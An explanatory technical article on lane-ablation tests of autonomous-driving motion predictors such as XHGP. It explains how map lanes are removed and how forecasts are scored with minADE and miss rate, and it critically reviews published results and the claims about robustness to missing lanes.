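# Lane-Ablation Testing of Driving Predictors: How Removing Map Information Changes Forecasts and What Robustness to Missing Maps Should Mean

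## What a driving predictor sees and how lanes are removed

A motion predictor is a model, today usually a neural network, that takes in a map of the lanes and the recent movements of traffic around an automated vehicle, and outputs the likely positions of other road users over the next few seconds. *Long-term Traffic Scene Prediction via Polynomial Representations in Autonomous Driving* (Yao, 2026) describes the standard arrangement, in which perception software supplies the map and data on the surrounding traffic, the predictor forecasts how the traffic will move, and a planner treats those forecasts as constraints on the automated vehicle's path. Some newer systems train a single network from sensor input to planned path, but the competitive ones typically keep motion prediction as an explicit step.

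In a lane-ablation test, researchers delete pieces of the map and compare the forecasts before and after. If a deleted piece lay on the road a car was about to take, the new forecast may show the car slowing down behind the vehicle ahead or taking another route, or it may not change. Interpreting any of these outcomes requires knowing the predictor's inputs and outputs and how researchers score it.

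### One intersection

In an invented example, a car, the focal vehicle, drives at 10 metres per second towards an intersection 30 metres away. Its lane splits there into one branch that runs straight on and another that turns right. Another car, the lead vehicle, is 15 metres in front. A few seconds later the focal vehicle slows and turns right, but that part of the recording is hidden from the predictor.

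The test follows the format of nuScenes, a public dataset of 1,000 twenty-second driving scenes from Boston and Singapore. The predictor receives 2 seconds of motion history and outputs several trajectories, called modes, for the following 6 seconds. Each mode has twelve positions, half a second apart. The predictor outputs several modes because the same history fits several futures. The predictor in *Towards Explainable Motion Prediction using Heterogeneous Graph Representations* (Carrasco Limeros, Majchrowska et al., 2022) outputs ten, each with a probability. At the invented intersection, six of the ten might go straight on at different speeds, three might turn right and one might stop behind the lead vehicle.

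### The three inputs

The motion history is a short list of measured states. In the 2022 predictor, each state holds a position, a speed, an acceleration, a yaw rate (how fast the vehicle is turning) and a flag that separates vehicles from pedestrians. History alone supports only a rough forecast. *Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Driving based on Multi-Head Attention* (Messaoud, Deo and colleagues, 2020) reports results on nuScenes for a baseline that held the current speed and heading constant. After 6 seconds, its predicted position was on average 11.21 metres from the recorded one.

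The predictor receives other road users in the same format. The lead vehicle is an obstacle, but it also provides information about the road, because cars tend to follow lanes. Carrasco Limeros and colleagues found that their predictor gave strong weight to roadside pedestrians and vehicles that took no real part in the scene but marked the limits of the road. They suggest this happened because their map held only lane centrelines, with no road edges. Deleting a lane therefore may not remove all the information about where it was.

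The third input is the map, usually a high-definition (HD) map. *nuScenes Revisited* (Fong, Liong and colleagues, 2025) describes how the nuScenes team made its map. The team drove mapping vehicles along each road, preferably at least twice, and combined the laser scans into a three-dimensional model. Annotators then drew lanes, crossings, stop lines and traffic lights on a flattened view of the model, with a tolerance of about 10 centimetres. The map also records which lane leads into which.

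### Three forms of the same map

A predictor can receive this map as a picture, as a set of lines or as a network.

The picture is a raster image of the road from above. Messaoud and colleagues used one of 500 by 500 pixels, each 10 centimetres wide, which reached 40 metres ahead of the vehicle, 10 metres behind it and 25 metres to each side. An image-recognition network then extracted features from it. Early predictors commonly worked this way. The drawback is limited range, because the number of pixels grows with the square of the distance covered. The image omits everything outside the frame. If the car at the invented intersection went straight on at its present speed, it would travel 60 metres in 6 seconds and leave an image of that size after 4 seconds.

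Lane polylines represent each centreline or boundary as a series of ordered points instead of pixels. Fong and colleagues report that predictors using polylines perform well with fewer parameters than those using raster images. According to Yao, recent leading predictors use polylines, commonly with attention, which assigns a weight to each element of the scene and combines their information according to those weights. Yao's own predictor describes each line by the few coefficients of a polynomial curve.

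A lane graph adds links between lane segments. Carrasco Limeros and colleagues cut the centrelines into segments 20 metres long. Every point on a segment has a position, a heading and four yes-or-no entries for stop line, turn stop, crosswalk and traffic light. One kind of link joins a segment to its successor along the lane, and another joins nearby segments that point in similar directions. At the invented intersection, the last segment before the junction has two successors, one for each branch. The 2022 predictor samples candidate routes from this graph and then produces trajectories along them.

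Removing a lane changes the input differently depending on the form of the map, so two papers can both report that they "removed a lane" after making rather different changes. Painting over a lane in a raster image leaves a blank patch, which may still look like road if the drivable area has its own colour. Deleting a segment from a lane graph removes both its shape and its links, and may cut off everything beyond it. Blanking the segment's coordinates but keeping its links removes less.

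### Scoring a forecast

Researchers score forecasts against the one future that the recording contains. Write *y* with subscript *t* for the recorded position at step *t*, and *ŷ* with subscripts *k* and *t* for the position in forecast *k* at that step. With *T* steps and *K* forecasts, the two standard distance measures for one vehicle are:

$$\text{minADE}_K=\min_{k}\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\lVert \hat{y}_{k,t}-y_t\rVert, \qquad \text{minFDE}_K=\min_{k}\lVert \hat{y}_{k,T}-y_T\rVert$$

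The minimum average displacement error, minADE, is the mean distance in metres between the recorded path and the best of the *K* forecasts. The minimum final displacement error, minFDE, uses only the distance at the last position. A dataset's score is the average over all its cases. When a predictor outputs more than *K* trajectories, evaluators keep the *K* most probable. The formula above defines the best forecast separately for each measure, whereas *RESET* (2023), which uses the Argoverse 2 dataset, selects the forecast with the closest endpoint and computes both measures from it.

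The word "best" has large consequences. Suppose the predictor outputs these five forecasts for the car that in fact turned right (all figures invented):

| Forecast | Probability | Average error (m) | Final error (m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight on, steady speed | 0.40 | 9.0 | 27.0 |
| Straight on, slower | 0.25 | 7.0 | 20.0 |
| Straight on, faster | 0.20 | 12.0 | 35.0 |
| Stop behind the lead vehicle | 0.10 | 5.0 | 14.0 |
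| Turn right | 0.05 | 0.6 | 1.2 |

With *K* = 5, minADE is 0.6 metres and minFDE is 1.2 metres. These are excellent scores, even though the predictor put 95% of the probability on things that did not happen. With *K* = 1, only the most probable forecast counts, and the same output has a minADE of 9 metres and a minFDE of 27 metres. Real predictors show the same gap. The most probable forecast of Messaoud and colleagues' 2020 model ended 8.65 metres from the recorded position on average, while the best of its fifteen most probable forecasts ended 1.67 metres away.

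Taking the minimum is reasonable because going straight on was a sensible forecast at that intersection, and averaging over all five forecasts would penalize the predictor for including it. But the minimum ignores poor forecasts that accompany a good one, a weakness that Deo and Trivedi (2020) point out in *Trajectory Forecasts in Unknown Environments Conditioned on Grid-Based Plans* for minADE, minFDE and miss rate. In a lane-ablation test, it can therefore overstate or understate the effect of deleting a lane. If deleting the right-turn lane turns the last forecast in the table into another straight-on one and leaves the other four unchanged, minADE rises from 0.6 to 5 metres. If the deletion instead sends the other four off the road and leaves the right turn unchanged, minADE stays at 0.6 metres.

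Miss rate is the share of cases in which no forecast comes close enough to the recorded path. Datasets disagree about "close enough", and they also differ in how much history they supply:

| Dataset | History | Forecast | A case is a miss when |
|---|---|---|---|
| nuScenes | 2 s | 6 s | every forecast is more than 2 m off at some moment |
| Argoverse 2 | 5 s | 6 s | every forecast ends more than 2 m off |
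| Waymo Open | 1.1 s | 8 s | every forecast breaks a lateral or lengthwise limit that scales with speed |

The Argoverse rule comes from the dataset's paper, *Argoverse 2* (2023). The nuScenes rule is stricter, because the largest error along a trajectory can never be smaller than the error at its end. Suppose a forecast brakes too late and runs 3 metres ahead of the real car halfway through the turn, but finishes within 1 metre of it. That forecast is a hit under the Argoverse rule and a miss under the nuScenes rule. Miss rates from the two datasets are therefore not comparable, even for the same predictor. In Waymo's *interaction prediction* challenge, a single joint forecast must also be close enough for every vehicle in the group at once.

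Off-road rate can be computed from the predictions and the drivable area, without a recorded future, but papers count it in several ways. Suppose a model predicts ten trajectories of twelve points each, and one leaves the road for its last three points. Deo and Trivedi count points, which gives 3 out of 120, or 2.5%. *GC-GAT* (2025) likewise measures how much of the predicted trajectory lies outside the drivable area. Carrasco Limeros and colleagues count trajectories, which gives 1 out of 10, or 10%. Hagenus, Mathiesen and colleagues (2024), in *A survey on robustness in trajectory prediction for autonomous vehicles*, define the rate as the probability that all the trajectories have at least one point off the road. This scene adds nothing to that rate because nine of its trajectories stay on the road. None of these versions detects a predicted trajectory that enters oncoming traffic, since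 the opposite lane is also drivable.

### Ways to change the map

Researchers have altered the map input in six main ways.

- Random deletion removes lane segments by chance until only a chosen share, the lane recall, remains, as if a detector had overlooked the rest.
- Deletion of critical lanes removes segments on the path the focal vehicle took in the recording, or on another path it could plausibly have taken.
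- Removal of the whole map leaves the predictor with motion history and other road users only.
- Replacement of a lane puts a different lane in the place of the one on which the forecast is conditioned.
- Distortion of the road keeps the lanes and their connections but bends or shifts their shape.
- Retraining without a map produces a second predictor that has never had lanes as input, for comparison with the one that has.

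The term "lane ablation" comes from a 2022 experiment by Carrasco Limeros and colleagues, who deleted random lanes, critical lanes or every lane. Roadworks, outdated maps and detection failures also cause gaps in lane information on real roads.

Retraining a predictor without lanes measures something different from deleting lanes at test time. A predictor trained without lanes can learn to extract more from motion history and traffic. A predictor trained on complete maps has not had to do this during training, so when a test removes the lanes, some of the extra error may come from the unfamiliar input rather than the missing information. The error after deletion can therefore be large even if the map adds fairly little.

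### Two questions

Carrasco Limeros and colleagues concluded from their tests that their predictor "relies heavily on lane information" and that it is "robust to failures in the detection of some lane segments". Both statements can be true because they refer to different deletions, but they show how much the conclusion depends on what the test removed. If the forecast stays the same after a deletion, the predictor may not have used the deleted lane, or the neighbouring segments, the motion history and the lead vehicle may have held the same information. If the forecast changes, the deleted input mattered in that scene, but the change alone does not show whether the forecast improved.

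The second question is which response is right. Hagenus and colleagues describe robustness as consistent output when the motion history is slightly perturbed. Applied to maps, this would favour a forecast that stays the same when a lane disappears. At the invented intersection, the right-turn lane could be missing from the map because a detector overlooked it, or because a road crew closed it and the map was updated to match. The map input is the same either way. An unchanged forecast seems correct in the first case, because drivers will still use the lane, but wrong in the second.

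## Removing lanes at random: the 2022 nuScenes experiment

In the 2022 experiment, Carrasco Limeros and colleagues deleted increasing shares of the lane segments from a trained predictor's input and measured its error on nuScenes after each deletion. They had built the predictor, XHGP (Explainable Heterogeneous Graph-based Policy), to make it easier to find which parts of a scene influence a forecast. It extends PGP (Prediction via Graph-based Policy), which Deo, Wolff and Beijbom (2021) introduced in *Multimodal Trajectory Prediction Conditioned on Lane-Graph Traversals*. Because both predictors forecast along sampled lane routes, a missing lane can affect the forecast at several stages.

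### From lane graph to trajectory

XHGP starts by turning the scene into a graph of up to 100 nodes, one for each vehicle, pedestrian and 20-metre lane segment. The graph covers 50 metres to either side of the focal vehicle, 20 metres behind it and 80 metres ahead. XHGP links each vehicle to the lane segments within 10 metres and to the vehicles and pedestrians within 20 metres. It links the focal vehicle to every lane segment in the area.

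A recurrent network, which processes a sequence one item at a time, then compresses each node's data into 32 numbers. Next, XHGP uses attention to add information from neighbouring nodes. For each node, it assigns weights to the neighbours of each type, and the weights within a type add up to 1. A second set of weights determines how much each type counts. XHGP has two of these attention layers, so a lane segment receives information from nodes up to two links away.

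Next comes a learned policy, which assigns a probability to each step from one segment *u* to a following or neighbouring segment *v*:

$$\pi(v\mid u)=\frac{e^{s(u,v)}}{\sum_{w}e^{s(u,w)}}$$

A small network computes the score *s* from the focal vehicle's motion and the data on both segments. The sum runs over all links that leave *u*, including one that ends the route. Sampling one step after another produces a complete route. Deo and colleagues trained the policy by behaviour cloning, adjusting it to give high probability to the links that real drivers had followed.

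The last stage, the decoder, uses only the segments on the sampled route. It combines them with the focal vehicle's motion history and a random vector, and outputs the twelve future positions. The random vector allows the same route to produce trajectories with different speeds. PGP samples 200 trajectories and groups them into ten clusters, whose centres become the ten modes. XHGP decodes trajectories the same way.

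### What a missing segment changes

Deleting a lane segment first changes the attention weights. Suppose three neighbouring segments have weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. If the first is deleted and the scores of the other two stay the same, their weights rise to 0.6 and 0.4, and the node's description of its surroundings changes.

Removing a lane also changes the policy's probabilities. At the last segment before the invented intersection, the policy might assign 0.6 to going straight, 0.3 to turning right and 0.1 to ending the route. If the right-turn segment and its link are removed, the other two probabilities become 0.86 and 0.14, and no route leads into the turn. If only the segment's data are removed and the link stays, a route can still enter the turn, but the decoder receives no information about where the turn goes. In both cases the motion history still reaches the decoder directly,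 so XHGP can produce a forecast even without any lanes.

Random deletion also damages a larger share of routes than of lane segments. *Towards trustworthy multi-modal motion prediction*, by the same group (Carrasco Limeros, Majchrowska and colleagues, 2023), describes masking each lane segment independently with a fixed probability. The car in the invented example would travel 60 metres in 6 seconds, usually crossing four segments. All four survive in 81% of cases when 5% of segments are masked (0.95 to the fourth power), in 41% when 20% are masked, and in 6% when half are masked.

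### The results for lanes

The table gives the results for XHGP. The column of increases follows from the published errors.

| Lane recall | minADE₅ (m) | Increase | minADE₁₀ (m) | Miss rate₅ | Miss rate₁₀ | BC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.27 | – | 0.94 | 53% | 34% | 1.85 |
| 95% | 1.36 | 7% | 1.00 | 54% | 36% | 2.18 |
| 90% | 1.44 | 13% | 1.05 | 57% | 39% | 2.47 |
| 80% | 1.61 | 27% | 1.16 | 61% | 43% | 3.08 |
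| 50% | 2.11 | 66% | 1.51 | 70% | 55% | 3.98 |
| 20% | 2.49 | 96% | 1.83 | 76% | 62% | 4.07 |
| 0% | 2.72 | 114% | 2.11 | 80% | 64% | 3.86 |

minADE₅ rises almost linearly, by about 1.7 centimetres for each percentage point of lanes removed, until recall falls to 50%. After that it rises by a little over 1 centimetre per point. The first 5% of deletions raises the error as much per segment as later deletions do, which suggests that neighbouring segments can't fully make up for even a few missing ones. This seems to conflict with the group's finding, from inspecting a handful of scenes by eye, that removing a single segment on the car's path changed almost nothing. Both can be true if most forecasts hardly change and a minority change a great deal.

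The miss rate rises less steeply because XHGP already misses in 53% of cases with the full map under the strict nuScenes rule. Moving those forecasts further from the recorded path does not add to the miss count.

BC stands for behavioural cloning, and the column is most likely the quantity that Deo and colleagues minimized when they trained PGP's policy:

$$\text{BC}=\sum_{(u,v)}-\log \pi(v\mid u)$$

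The sum covers the links that the focal vehicle followed in the recording, and lower values are better. If the policy gave probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 (invented figures) to the two links a car followed, BC is 0.22 + 1.61 = 1.83, and the probability of the whole route is 16%. On this reading, an average BC of 1.85 corresponds to a typical probability of about 16% for the recorded route, and 4.07 to about 2%.

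Oddly, BC improves slightly as recall falls from 20% to 0%. The few remaining lanes may lead the policy to assign too much probability to the wrong routes, and the logarithm penalizes confident mistakes most heavily. With no lane data, the policy would have little basis for preferring one link to another.

The table gives a BC value even at 0% recall. An empty graph would have no links to score, which suggests that the masking blanked the segments' data but left the links in place. A real detector that misses a lane would supply neither the data nor the links, so the table may understate the effect of such a failure.

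### Removing other road users

Other road users affected the error much less. When the group removed all of them, minADE₅ rose from 1.27 to 1.38 metres, or 9%, and the miss rate over five forecasts rose from 53% to 58%. Removing 5% of the lane segments had about the same effect on minADE₅.

The rows for partial removal do not allow a fair comparison between lanes and road users. *Explainable MP* (Carrasco Limeros, Majchrowska and colleagues, 2022) removed whole lane segments, but it masked random frames of the road users that interacted with the focal vehicle. Each history has five frames (two seconds at two frames per second, plus the current frame), and a vehicle disappears only if all five are masked. This happens to 3% of vehicles at a recall of 50% and to 33% at a recall of 20%. The other vehicles keep at least one measured position. A matched test was possible, since the released code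 has separate settings for masking whole vehicles, whole pedestrians and single frames.

The XHGP table's road-user rows at 95, 90, 80 and 50% recall may well describe a different predictor, PGP. All twenty figures match those that Carrasco Limeros and colleagues report for PGP in a similar test in the 2023 paper. The two predictors started from different errors, 1.30 metres for PGP and 1.27 for XHGP, so such exact agreement is unlikely to be chance. If the rows do describe PGP, the apparent rise from 1.27 to 1.30 metres at 95% recall comes from the change of predictor, not from missing road users. The rows for complete removal differ between the papers (1.38 metres for XHGP and 1.42 for PGP), so they are safer to compare with the lane results.

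The effect was also small when Deo and colleagues trained a version of PGP without attention to surrounding road users: its minADE₅ was 1.33 metres instead of 1.30. Carrasco Limeros and colleagues offer two reasons: a car's own motion and the road layout are usually enough to forecast its path, and nuScenes has few scenes in which another road user determines what the car does. Other road users still matter for safety. A forecast that runs into a stopped car may be only a few metres off, and minADE adds no penalty for the collision.

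### Does XHGP rely heavily on lanes?

Carrasco Limeros and colleagues concluded that it does, and the contrast between 114% and 9% supports that conclusion. Their 2023 paper adds results for PGP and for DenseTNT, a predictor that first generates possible endpoints instead of sampling a route through the lane graph. They tested DenseTNT on the first Argoverse dataset, with twelve forecasts per vehicle. The figures below are increases in minADE over each predictor's result with complete input.

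| Predictor | 95% of lanes | 90% of lanes | 80% of lanes | No other road users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XHGP | 7% | 13% | 27% | 9% |
| PGP | 5% | 8% | 18% | 9% |
| DenseTNT | 2% | 5% | 12% | 5% |

Removing a fifth of the lanes worsened all three predictors' forecasts more than removing all other road users. DenseTNT's errors increased less than the others', but it forecast only 3 seconds ahead instead of 6, and about 91% of the manoeuvres in its data were straight ahead. Because its task was easier, the smaller increases do not show that its design copes better with missing lanes. Its miss rate still rose from 4.3% to 12.0% when lane recall fell to 70%.

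At 80% recall, BC more than doubled for PGP, from 1.91 to 4.01, but rose only from 1.85 to 3.08 for XHGP. Yet PGP's minADE increased less. Greater damage to the policy therefore did not lead to a greater increase in distance error, perhaps because minADE measures only the best of the five trajectories.

The 114% is an upper estimate of what the lanes contribute, because it includes any error caused by the unfamiliar input. The published retraining experiments on PGP cannot be used to separate out that error, because every version kept the lane graph.

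### Is the output sensible without lanes?

Carrasco Limeros and colleagues also write that the results "are still sensible when no lanes are detected". They repeat this in the 2023 journal version, which also stresses the need for accurate road-layout data. They give no threshold for "sensible", so the claim needs some outside comparison.

Trajectron++, from 2020, has a minADE₅ of 1.88 metres on nuScenes with its inputs intact. XHGP does better than that with 80% of its lanes (1.61 metres) but worse with 50% (2.11 metres). With no lanes, XHGP has a minADE₅ of 2.72 metres, worse than every entry in the leaderboard table that *GC-GAT* reproduces. The weakest of those is MultiPath, at 2.32 metres.

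The papers describe the data behind these figures differently. *GC-GAT* refers to the nuScenes test set, while Carrasco Limeros and colleagues refer to the benchmark's challenge split. The figures probably come from the same cases, because Deo writes in the notes to a later version of the PGP code that evaluating on the validation set should reproduce the leaderboard entry. The XHGP code includes the same note.

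Simple extrapolation is easier to beat. The constant-speed baseline of Messaoud and colleagues was 11.21 metres off after 6 seconds. If its error grew in proportion to time, or to the square of time, its average error over the whole path would be roughly 4 to 6 metres. XHGP without lanes has a lower average error, but the comparison favours it because it makes five predictions and the baseline makes only one.

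minADE also does not distinguish between errors along the lane and errors across it. An average error of 2.72 metres is a little over half the length of a car if it is along the lane, but across the lane it would put most of the car in the next one.

The table also doesn't show whether the forecasts stayed on the road. Carrasco Limeros and colleagues report an off-road rate of 3% for XHGP with the full map, but they don't report a rate for the tests with missing lanes. For DenseTNT, the share of trajectories inside the drivable area fell only from 97.1% to 96.7% when 30% of the lanes were missing. This is mild evidence that forecasts on mostly straight routes stay on the road when some lanes are missing. For XHGP with no lanes at all, the results support a narrower claim than "sensible". Its best forecast is usually closer to the recorded path than simple extrapolation would be, but in 80%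 of cases none of its five most probable forecasts stays within 2 metres of that path.

### Tests of newer predictors

XHGP's results with a complete map are no longer among the best. In the 2025 table in *GC-GAT*, a predictor called LAformer has a minADE₅ of 1.19 metres. We can't tell from better accuracy with complete input how fast the error would grow as lanes are removed. A robustness test may also disrupt an input other than the map. *SHARP* (2026) presents a predictor that carries information forward from one short window of observations to the next. To simulate tracking errors, its developers left the lanes intact and either randomly assigned or deleted the matches between vehicles in consecutive windows. *SHARP* reports that the method still worked well.

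The survey *Trends in Motion Prediction Toward Deployable and Generalizable Autonomy* (2025) calls for evaluations of predictors to account explicitly for errors in the detection and tracking that supply their input. The 2022 table accounts for missed lanes, but only on the assumption that a detector misses each segment independently. A real detector may miss several adjoining segments at once, for example behind a parked lorry, and so remove a whole route while overall recall stays high.

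## Removing the lanes a car was about to take: four scenes

Random deletion seldom removes a whole route. All four segments of a 60-metre route disappear in about one case in 600 at 80% lane recall, and in 6% of cases at 50% recall. Carrasco Limeros and colleagues deliberately removed whole routes in a second test of XHGP. They compared the forecasts by eye in individual scenes and did not calculate an error.

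### Choosing the lanes

The group used the recordings to find the path that the focal vehicle followed during the 6 seconds hidden from the predictor. They masked some of that path's lane segments, then all of them. In one scene they masked two plausible paths. The forecasts stayed practically the same when a single segment was missing, but generally moved to another plausible route when more were missing.

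A single gap may do little harm because the segments on either side show where the road goes. XHGP's attention layers also pass information between segments up to two links apart. Both should help more on a straight stretch than at a turn, where the missing 20 metres may contain most of the bend. The group does not report where on the path the single gaps were, so the finding may not hold for the first segment of a turn.

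Real detectors miss lanes without regard to where the car will go next. Masking the car's actual path is therefore a stress test, and it can't show how often a real gap would change a forecast. It also largely predetermines the error score, because minADE will almost always rise when removing the recorded path moves the forecasts to another route, however sensible that route is.

A useful comparison would be to mask the same number of segments on a branch the car did not take. If the forecasts changed just as much, XHGP would be reacting to missing segments in general rather than to the loss of the "critical" lanes in particular.

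### The four scenes

Carrasco Limeros and colleagues published a pair of pictures for each of four scenes, showing the forecasts before and after masking. Their 2022 preprint and the 2023 journal version describe the results differently.

| Scene | Masked lanes | 2022 account | 2023 account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right turn | Lanes on the recorded path, with the road straight on left open | Most modes go straight on; one unlikely mode turns right | All modes go straight on |
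| Slowing | The whole recorded path | Most forecasts slow sharply and seem to follow the vehicle ahead | Most forecasts slow sharply and miss the turn |
| Single route | Lanes on the recorded path, the only plausible one | Forecasts change slightly; the least likely one leaves the road | Forecasts change slightly and obey the traffic rules |
| Merge | Lanes on two plausible paths | The likeliest forecasts turn right, where a lane remains | Most forecasts turn right; any that follow the merging lane get its curve wrong |

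Neither version reports how many scenes the group examined or how it selected these four. Neither gives speeds or distances for the forecasts, only words such as "most" and "drastically". The pictures show that XHGP can respond in these ways, but not how often it does.

Small differences between the two accounts probably mean little. XHGP samples its trajectories at random, so running it again on the same scene can add or remove an unlikely mode. In a separate test with a crossing bicycle, two of the ten modes turn right and eight slow down in the 2022 version, compared with three and seven in the 2023 version. The change in the slowing scene matters more because the group replaced its explanation.

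### Forecasts that take another route

In the right-turn and merge scenes, the forecasts moved to a road that still had lanes on the map. The 2022 preprint describes this as a search for an alternative route. In the 2023 version, Carrasco Limeros and colleagues call the right turn in the merge scene a more conservative choice and treat the changed forecasts as evidence that the model adapts to incomplete information.

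But XHGP's route sampling could produce the same result without such adaptation, because when a link disappears, its probability goes to the remaining links, as at the invented intersection.

*From Prediction to Planning With Goal Conditioned Lane Graph Traversals* (Hallgarten, Stoll and Zell, 2023) used this property to turn PGP, the predictor that XHGP extends, into a planner for the automated vehicle. It set the probability of every link off the intended route to zero, which guarantees that every sampled route follows the intended one and requires no retraining. On the nuPlan driving dataset, this reduced the average error of the selected trajectory from 1.82 to 1.59 metres.

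The number of modes that switch is also weak evidence. Deo and colleagues show that when a scene has few plausible routes, PGP uses its ten modes for different speeds along the same route. If masking leaves only the road straight ahead, all ten modes should go straight ahead by design.

Two details suggest that the masking left the links into the masked lanes in place, as in the tests behind the recall table. In the 2022 account, one mode still turned right, and in the 2023 account, some forecasts headed along the masked merging lane but got its curve wrong. Motion history alone might have produced these forecasts, but the wrong curve fits better with a route through a lane whose shape was blank.

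In that case the policy could still select the masked lanes but gave them low scores. XHGP was probably never trained on blank segments, so the low scores could be accidental and unrelated to the road itself.

In the published scenes, the car could plausibly have taken the remaining route, so both explanations fit the forecasts. A harder scene would help to distinguish them. Suppose a car approaches at 15 metres per second and the only lane left is a sharp turn. If the model forecasts that the car will take the turn at an impossible speed, the forecast route depends mainly on which lanes remain. If it forecasts that the car will slow down first or continue straight, the car's motion also has a strong influence.

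### Forecasts that stay the same

In the single-route scene, the forecasts changed only slightly. The group attributes this to the car having nowhere else to go. But XHGP no longer had the lanes that showed this, so some other input must have supplied the information.

The 2022 preprint attributes the one off-road forecast to the predictor having only the right-hand lane to go by, which was separate from the car's own lane. XHGP may therefore have used the neighbouring lane as a substitute. If so, the stable forecasts would show that it relied on a different part of the map, not that it could do without a map. Alternatively, the car may already have been turning, so that its yaw rate was enough to continue the curve. Masking the neighbouring lane as well would test the first explanation, and replacing the motion history with a straight one would test the second.

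The off-road forecast also deserves attention despite its low probability. One trajectory in ten leaves the road, so the off-road rate for this scene is 10%, compared with an average of 3% for XHGP with the full map. One scene cannot establish that the rate rises when lanes are missing, but the group could have calculated the rate with missing lanes for the whole dataset.

In the caption for this scene, "stay robust" means that the predictions hardly change. But the 2022 preprint also concludes from all four scenes that the model is robust to some missing lane segments because its forecasts remain diverse and sensible, even though they changed a great deal in the right-turn and merge scenes. With both meanings in use, a forecast can count as robust whether it stays the same or takes a different road, so few results could count against the claim. The journal version drops the general conclusion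 and calls for more work on robustness, but keeps the word "robust" in the caption.

### Forecasts that slow down

The slowing scene is the hardest to interpret. After the group masked the whole recorded path, most forecasts had the car moving much more slowly. The 2022 explanation is that XHGP, without lanes to go by, relied on the vehicle in front. The 2023 version no longer mentions that vehicle and instead attributes the result to missing road information, which kept the forecasts from capturing the turn.

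XHGP's design allows the lead-vehicle explanation because it links nearby vehicles directly, so information about a lead vehicle can reach the description of the focal vehicle without passing through a lane. PGP has no such links and adds information about other vehicles only to the lane segments near them. If following the lead vehicle caused the slowdown in XHGP, the same masking might affect PGP differently.

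XHGP also appears to respond to vehicles ahead when the map is intact. In a separate test, Carrasco Limeros and colleagues inserted a vehicle into a roundabout, and the forecasts slowed to follow it. In another scene, they changed a bicycle's path so that it crossed in front of the focal vehicle, then ran the predictor with and without the lead vehicle. The forecasts followed the lead vehicle when it was present and were less cautious than when it was removed. Following another vehicle can therefore make a forecast faster or slower, depending on what that vehicle does.

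A different predictor gave a similar result. In *What-If Motion Prediction for Autonomous Driving* (2020), replacing the leading vehicle with a stopped one reduced the final speed of a representative forecast from 10.3 to 3.3 metres per second. These tests make the 2022 explanation plausible, but they all kept the lanes, so they can't show that the lead vehicle caused the slowdown after the lanes were removed.

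The main alternative explanation is that XHGP forecasts lower speeds whenever important lanes are removed, even on an empty road. The design suggests a way this could happen, though the effect has not been measured. If masked segments receive low scores, the link that ends the route becomes more likely and the sampled routes get shorter. Deo and colleagues first trained the decoder on the routes that cars had taken, and a car whose route contained few segments had usually travelled only a short distance. The decoder could therefore have learned to produce slow trajectories for short routes.

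The focal vehicle's braking is another possible cause, since drivers usually slow before a turn. A forecast made with the lanes can show the car braking, turning and speeding up again, but without them XHGP may just continue the braking in the motion history.

Averaging is a less convincing explanation. If the sampled trajectories in a cluster point in different directions, the mode that represents them is shorter than any of them. For example, averaging two straight 30-metre paths, one 20 degrees to the left of centre and the other 20 degrees to the right, gives a path of about 28 metres. This loss is too small to explain a drastic slowdown unless the clusters were very wide.

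### A test of the lead-vehicle explanation

The published scene has forecasts with and without lanes, but the lead vehicle is present in both. To find out whether the lead vehicle caused the slowdown, researchers would also need to remove it, once with the lanes in place and once without them. That gives four versions. The table shows invented figures for how far the car is forecast to travel in 6 seconds, with two possible results for the last version.

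| | Lead vehicle present | Lead vehicle absent |
|---|---|---|
| Lanes present | 30 m | 34 m |
| Lanes absent | 12 m | 13 m *or* 30 m |

In the left-hand column, the forecast shortens from 30 to 12 metres when the lanes are removed, as the 2022 preprint describes. By itself, this drop fits both explanations.

If the forecast covers 13 metres with neither lanes nor lead vehicle, the 2022 explanation is wrong for this scene, because the missing lanes cause the slowdown, not the lead vehicle. Removing the lanes would shorten the forecast by 21 metres even with nothing in front of the car, while removing the lead vehicle when the lanes are absent would lengthen it by only 1 metre.

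If the forecast covers 30 metres instead, the 2022 explanation is right. Removing the lanes then shortens the forecast by only 4 metres when there is no lead vehicle. Adding the lead vehicle shortens it by 4 metres with the lanes present and by 18 metres without them, so XHGP would be responding much more strongly to the vehicle ahead when it had no lanes.

One number summarizes the difference. With *d* for the distance covered:

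$$I=(d_{\text{lead only}}-d_{\text{neither}})-(d_{\text{both}}-d_{\text{lanes only}})$$

The first bracket is the effect of the lead vehicle without lanes, and the second is its effect with lanes. If *I* is well below zero, the lead vehicle shortens the forecast more when the lanes are missing, as the 2022 explanation predicts. The 30-metre result gives (12 − 30) − (30 − 34) = −14 metres, and the 13-metre result gives (12 − 13) − (30 − 34) = +3 metres. A real result could easily fall between the two. At 21 metres, for example, *I* would be −5 metres, and both the missing lanes and the lead vehicle would contribute to the slowdown.

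A result near 13 metres would still not explain why the predicted car slows when lanes are missing. Repeating the test on cars that approach at a steady speed would rule out continued braking as the cause. Recording how many segments each sampled route contains would show whether routes were ending early.

A result near 30 metres would require a check on the lead vehicle. Researchers could make it drive faster instead of deleting it. If the forecasts follow the vehicle, they should become longer.

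This test needs a score that compares forecasts with one another, whereas minADE compares them with the recorded path. *What Do They See?* (2026), which removes objects from the camera images of a driving model, compares the mean of the sampled trajectories before and after each removal. It rejects a best-of-*K* score because one sample may land close to the original forecast by chance. At an intersection, however, the mean of a right turn and a straight path may cross the pavement. For the slowing scene, averaging the distance covered in each mode, weighted by the mode's probability, would avoid both problems.

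*Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* (2026) applies the same logic to models that generate written explanations of their driving. The test removes the object that a model's explanation identifies as relevant to its action, reruns the model and checks whether both the explanation and the planned path change. It reports the change in path relative to the change caused by blanking the cameras, which gives each model its own scale. A similar scale for XHGP could be the change in distance from removing all lanes and other road users together.

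### Earlier results on maps and other vehicles

Zaech, Dai and colleagues (2020), in *Action Sequence Predictions of Vehicles in Urban Environments*, tested all four combinations of including or leaving out the map and other road users, although for a different task. Their network predicted whether a vehicle would keep its lane, change lane or turn during the next 3 seconds. They scored it by mean average precision, which runs from 0 to 1 and gives each manoeuvre equal weight, however rare.

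| | No other road users | Other road users |
|---|---|---|
| No map | 0.375 | 0.490 |
| Map | 0.602 | 0.614 |

Information about other road users raised the score by 0.115 without the map but by only 0.012 with it. Zaech and colleagues concluded that the two inputs contain some of the same information. This supports the general idea behind the 2022 explanation, that surrounding traffic becomes more useful when the map is missing.

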